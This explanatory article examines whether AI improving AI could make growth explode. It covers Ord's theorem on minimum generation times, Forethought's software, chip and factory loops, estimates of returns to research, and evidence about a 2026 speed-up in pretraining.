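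AI would keep taking over more tasks, so Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, yearly growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, weak links delay explosive growth but do not prevent it. Growth then approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

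These forecasts rest on rough measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated in the past, a step they call "heroic". Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because it predicts that automation will arrive sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow.

The small gains in the table are also averages for the whole economy, where computing is a small share of the work. Computing is a much larger share of AI research, so the same speedup would have a much larger effect there. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could rapidly get better at improving AI software without improving as much at other valuable work. Machines could then far surpass people at programming and mathematics while the output of houses, meals and medical care grew slowly.

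## Can growth still explode if each round of improvement takes a minimum time?

If every round of improvement takes at least some fixed time, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time, but it can still be extremely fast. If each round doubled computing speed, a two-month minimum would allow speed to grow up to 64-fold a year, while a two-year minimum would keep growth no faster than Moore's law. The length of the minimum therefore matters much more than whether the equations lead to infinity.

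### From a smooth curve to separate rounds

Many recent models of an intelligence explosion start from one equation. Let *A* be the capability of AI systems, and suppose that

*dA/dt* = *kA*^*r*

where *k* is a constant and *r* describes how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. Growth is exponential if *r* is 1, slower than exponential if *r* is lower, and singular if *r* is higher. In the singular case, if *A* starts at 1, it becomes infinite at

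*t*\* = 1/(*k*(*r* − 1))

If *k* is 1 per year, the solution reaches infinity after one year when *r* is 2 and after ten years when *r* is 1.1. Solomonoff's equations behave like the case *r* = 2 once the research community has grown large.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, Ord argues that this equation makes singular growth look too easy because it assumes that even the slightest gain immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, a better training method doesn't help AI researchers until someone has trained a model with it, and a better chip design doesn't help until a factory has made the chip.

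Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long. Those steps are short enough for a smooth equation to describe the howl well, but a round of AI improvement can last months or years.

Suppose instead that improvement comes in separate rounds, each adding *A*² to capability *A*, which is the step-by-step version of *r* = 2. Starting from 1, *A* rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but *A* is finite after any number of rounds. If each round takes one year, *A* has only reached 2 by the time the smooth equation reaches infinity.

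### When growth is singular

Rounds need not all take the same time, so Ord lets each have its own length. Let *T*ₙ be the generation time of round *n* and *A*ₙ the capability at the end of it. Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when two conditions both hold:

- the sum *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite
- *A*ₙ eventually passes every finite level.

If the sum of the rounds' durations is infinite, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so *A* is finite on that date. If *A*ₙ never passes some level, *A* cannot become infinite however many rounds there are. But if the sum is finite and *A*ₙ eventually passes every finite level, infinitely many rounds finish before one fixed date, and *A* grows without limit as that date approaches.

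The total time can be infinite even if the rounds keep getting shorter. Suppose round *n* takes 1/*n* years. Rounds 3 and 4 together take more than half a year, as do the next four rounds, the next eight, and so on, so the total grows without limit. If round *n* takes 1/*n*² years instead, the total never exceeds 1.65 years.

Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, round *n* takes 1/*n* units of time and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. Capability grows extremely fast, but the growth isn't singular. In another, round *n* takes slightly less time, 1/*n*^1.01, and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. This growth is singular, although if the first round took a year, *A* would take about a century to become infinite.

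A minimum time per round rules out a singularity, however large each improvement is. If every round takes at least *m* months, at most *t*/*m* rounds can finish in *t* months, and a finite number of finite improvements cannot add up to infinity.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, the time capability takes to double. If each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while every round takes as long as before. Ord imagines capability growing by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after that. If the pattern continued for a year, capability would grow about 310-fold. It would still be finite in every month, though someone using the standard equation might conclude that a singularity was coming.

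### How much of a speed-up would be enough

Yudkowsky's speed-doubling series meets both of Ord's conditions because each round takes half as long as the one before. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that much slower growth in speed would be enough. Suppose every round takes the same amount of work, so machines running twice as fast finish it in half the time. If generation *n* runs *n* times as fast as the first, the rounds shrink as 1/*n*, which is too slow for a singularity, but running *n*² times as fast is enough.

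The threshold is only just above *n*, the generation number. A speed-up of *n* ln *n* is slightly too small, but *n*(ln *n*)² is enough. At that rate, machines in the thousandth generation would be about 48,000 times as fast as those in the first. If speed doubled every generation, they would be more than 10³⁰⁰ times as fast.

Hardware could improve far more slowly than Moore's law and still meet Moravec's threshold for a singularity, but the threshold applies only if faster machines speed up all the work in a round. If some of the work always takes two months, no round can be shorter than that, even with infinitely fast machines.

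### An example with two months of other work

Suppose each round doubles the speed of computing. The first round needs 20 months of computing, and this time halves in every later round. Each round also needs 2 months of work that faster computers cannot shorten, such as putting a new model on a chip, for which Taalas allows two months.

Without those 2 months, the rounds take 20, 10, 5 months and so on, and the whole infinite series ends after 40 months. With them, *n* rounds take

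40(1 − 1/2ⁿ) + 2*n* months

| Round | Length of round | Total time | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 months | 22 months | 2 times |
| 2 | 12 months | 34 months | 4 times |
| 3 | 7 months | 41 months | 8 times |
| 5 | 3.3 months | 49 months | 32 times |
| 7 | 2.3 months | 54 months | 128 times |
| 10 | 2.04 months | 60 months | 1,024 times |

After 40 months, when speed would have become infinite without the delay, computers are only four times as fast as they were at the start. After 60 months they are 1,024 times as fast. From then on, each round takes barely more than two months, so speed doubles about six times a year, which is roughly a 64-fold increase. Kitchen expected this kind of outcome when he criticised Yudkowsky's series in 1996.

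The minimum time per round determines how fast growth can eventually become. The next table assumes that each round still brings one doubling. Its last column uses Forethought's estimate that better chips and more of them could provide 11 orders of magnitude of growth on Earth, or about 37 doublings.

| Minimum time per round | Fastest steady growth | Time for 37 doublings at that pace |
|---|---|---|
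| 1 month | 4,096-fold a year | 3 years |
| 2 months | 64-fold a year | 6 years |
| 6 months | 4-fold a year | 18 years |
| 2 years | 1.4-fold a year | 74 years |

A hardware-driven explosion could therefore take a few years or most of a century, depending on how quickly people or machines can turn a new design into working chips. Developing a chip such as OpenAI's Jalapeño takes years. Chip companies can release new chips more often by overlapping projects, but each chip still depends on research done with much older ones.

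### A limit on growth, not on useful speed

The two-month minimum in the example does not depend on whether people can perceive the improvement. Suppose a chatbot initially takes ten seconds to answer a question. After the seventh round, in month 54, it answers in less than a tenth of a second, and its users stop noticing further improvement. The eighth round still takes about two months and still doubles the speed of computing.

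The objection from instant computing limits how fast a computer can usefully become, while a minimum generation time limits only how quickly computers can improve. Slow human decisions could still lengthen that minimum. If a committee took a month to approve each new generation, the minimum would rise from two months to three, and the eventual growth would fall from 64-fold a year to 16-fold. How long people take to decide has little to do with the shortest delay they can detect.

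Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, but this is only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and designing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the most advanced chips, could take decades.

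Ord therefore thinks an explosion could plausibly have four phases. At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again but much faster than at first. Growth then slows as capability approaches some ceiling.

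If the ceiling in the worked example were a 100,000-fold increase, roughly Sandberg's estimate for switching speed in ordinary matter, computers would reach it after about 17 rounds, taking about 74 months. They would take just under 40 months if there were no minimum, and 31 years if every round took as long as the first. The minimum would nearly double the wait, but most of the time saved by faster rounds would remain.

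### Loops through software, chips and factories

Forethought describes three ways in which AI could speed up its own improvement. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, better data and better ways to use a finished model. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, chip manufacturer TSMC and lithography-machine maker ASML. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, and even mine the raw materials.

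Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because all of it takes place on computers and AI companies can easily record how their own staff do it. Chip research depends more on specialists who pass their skills from person to person, and its experiments need physical equipment. Chip production also requires advanced robots. Each loop would probably keep running when the next one started, which gives three possible kinds of explosion:

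| Kind of explosion | What AI has automated | Longest delay in a round | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software research | About three months, to train a model | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| AI-technology | Software and chip research | Many months, to make new chips | About 75% | About 18 orders |
| Full-stack | All research and chip production | Years, to build factories | About 90% | About 23 orders |

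These are very rough estimates, and the chances ignore regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. "Room for growth" refers to effective computing power, which counts better software as if it were more hardware. Of the 12 orders of magnitude for software, about 5 would come from making AI learn as efficiently as a person, and the other 7 from going beyond that.

An explosion in which robots build robots and chip factories has the longest delays, but it is also the most likely to accelerate. Doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build, and any improvement in the robots makes the next doubling quicker. The record of chip research also suggests that growth could accelerate, since each doubling of the total money and effort spent on it has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. AI would add only the thinking, so each doubling of its effort would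 have a smaller effect, but Forethought still expects more than one doubling of computing power per dollar in return.

A hardware-limited singularity would be an AI-technology or full-stack explosion, so each round of improvement would have a longer minimum time than in a software explosion. But that minimum might not stay fixed. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves by 6 orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI finds much quicker ways to make chips and factories. In another, software improvement fades after about 3 orders of magnitude, and the hardware loops then start slowly. If both the software and chip-technology loops prove too weak, a full-stack explosion could begin at about the pace of progress in 2020–2024 and take much longer to build up.

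Forethought even considers it conceivable that effective computing power could eventually double every day. Fruit flies can double in number within days, so living things already copy one kind of computer, the fly brain, that quickly. However, a fly brain cannot run arbitrary programs, and nobody knows whether a factory could make general-purpose chips at that speed. If effective computing power did double daily, it would use up all 23 orders of magnitude in 11 weeks, so it would hardly matter that the growth was still not singular.

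### Whether software research gets harder too quickly

Progress can slow down even when each round is short, because later improvements are usually harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Its first two papers double the efficiency of its software, so the same chips can then run two copies. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling takes only 50 per cent more papers than the last, they take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and an endless series of them would take 8 months in total.

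Whether progress accelerates depends on what economists call the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when the returns are above 1. This measure differs from *r* in the standard equation, though both have a threshold at 1. Returns of 1.2 correspond to an *r* of about 1.17.

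Epoch AI has estimated the returns in several fields, and Forethought cites a separate estimate for AI software as a whole. If software that is twice as efficient does research twice as fast, the estimates imply the following:

| Field | Returns to research | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| AI software as a whole | 1.2 | 89% |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 82% |
| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 | 77% |
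| Solving logical constraints | 3.5 | 61% |
| Linear programming, a method of planning | 1.1 | 94% |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 119% |

Most of the estimates are above 1, but not by enough to settle the question. They range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software as a whole and from 0.8 to 2.4 for image recognition. Progress would sharply slow down at the low end and speed up at the high end.

The estimates may also be too high for a period when computing power stays fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers methods that work much better in large training runs than in small ones. A company might discover such a method, make its training runs a thousand times larger and then credit the whole gain to better software. In a software explosion, the company could not expand its training runs so much, so the same discovery would help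 less.

Davidson guesses that the real bias is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. But even a small bias matters when the estimate is so close to the threshold. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, software appears to become about three times as efficient in a year, but only 2.5 times as efficient if computing power is held constant. A correction of that size would lower estimated returns from 1.2 to 1 or slightly less.

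Training time could slow a software explosion even if the returns are high. Suppose each doubling in Forethought's 8-month series also requires three months to train a new model. Ten doublings then take about 37 months instead of less than 8, and growth eventually approaches four doublings a year, or 16-fold. Forethought puts the recent growth of effective computing power at about tenfold a year, including growth from new hardware. With a three-month minimum, an explosion would therefore not be dramatically faster than recent progress.

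Developers could progress faster by fitting several doublings into each new model or by training models more quickly. Forethought points out that better software has repeatedly reduced the computing needed for a training run, so an AI could use later gains to shorten its runs. AI companies have preferred to use such gains to train more capable models. They might choose shorter runs if the advantage were large enough, but each run would still take some time.

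### A sharp change in early 2026

The clearest recent sign of faster progress comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of its own code that it kept out of their training data. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero.

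GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another. A score of 0.99 represents as much uncertainty as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 as much as a choice among 2.1.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores of 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's score to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, but would take about one year at the later rate.

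AI that improves AI probably explains only part of this change. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. OpenAI thinks AI could conceivably produce many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, but it bases this forecast largely on its experience with mathematics.

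gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power that it had not yet put into a larger training run. The pace would then reflect a backlog, and it could fall once OpenAI had cleared it. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but it fits the dates well and does not require AI to have done the research.

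The scores may not be fully comparable, either. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi reports Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, and it may not have corrected the scores for this. Zvi doubts that an artefact explains the curve, but notes that the sample of code is small.

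A larger problem is that log-perplexity leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) also points this out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives Anthropic's own pretraining curve. OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of the improvement came from teaching models to reason. The sevenfold change in slope is therefore good evidence that pretraining sped up, but it greatly exaggerates how much AI progress as a whole sped up.

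### Why a few years of data cannot reveal a singularity

Even a perfect pretraining curve could not show that growth was singular. Some of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity has an unknown minimum above zero. If the recent line continued from 0.76, it would reach zero in less than five years, so it must flatten before then. OpenAI expects small reductions near the limit to correspond to large gains in intelligence, so the curve could level off while the models kept improving quickly.

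METR's time horizon has the opposite defect. If a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's tests, its horizon would be infinite, but Ord notes that the model might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

A better measure would not be enough. By the theorem, no finite number of past rounds can settle whether the sum of all generation times is finite, because that depends on every round still to come. In the worked example, the first three rounds take 22, 12 and 7 months. By month 50, computers are 32 times as fast and the rounds are approaching their two-month minimum. Someone who knew only the first three figures might predict a singularity at about that time, expecting each round to keep taking a little over half as long as the last.

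The data on pretraining don't include generation times. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report them, especially for pretraining and for later training on problems with checkable answers. We would learn more about a possible singularity from a record of how long each round took and which steps were hard to shorten than from another capability score.

Existing capability scores can be interpreted in at least two ways. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and that each company's pace was steady before and after its jump. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. If AI is instead repeatedly speeding up its own improvement, the pace should increase further.

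Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, but not in all four of its measures. One, which gives models only five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools, shows a single steady trend. A new kind of training that helped with some tasks more than others would explain this more easily than a general explosion would.

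METR investigated Anthropic and attributed most of the company's speed-up to AI doing AI research, which supports the other reading. Zvi argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump, but that Anthropic's unreleased models make the progress look like a continuing acceleration. METR had access that outside critics lacked, so its judgment deserves considerable weight. But a single doubling of pace could be a one-off improvement or the first round of a loop, and we can only tell which from later rounds.

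### Dangerous growth without a singularity

Growth can be dangerous without being singular or even continuing to accelerate. Ord gives the example of AI research that becomes ten times faster and then stays at that pace. If people working alone would have reached capability *A*(*t*) at time *t*, the faster research reaches *A*(10*t*). The curve has the same shape, but ten years of progress happen in one. Research on AI safety and decisions by companies and governments might not speed up as much. Each new model could also be so much more capable than the last that society would have no chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones.

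Forethought's calculations raise a similar concern. If the returns to software research were only 0.7, each doubling would take 35 per cent longer than the one before. But if the first doubling took a month, software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year. Forethought considers that roughly comparable to how fast leading AI systems were improving when it made the estimate in 2025, except that the improvement would start from AI that could already do all the research.
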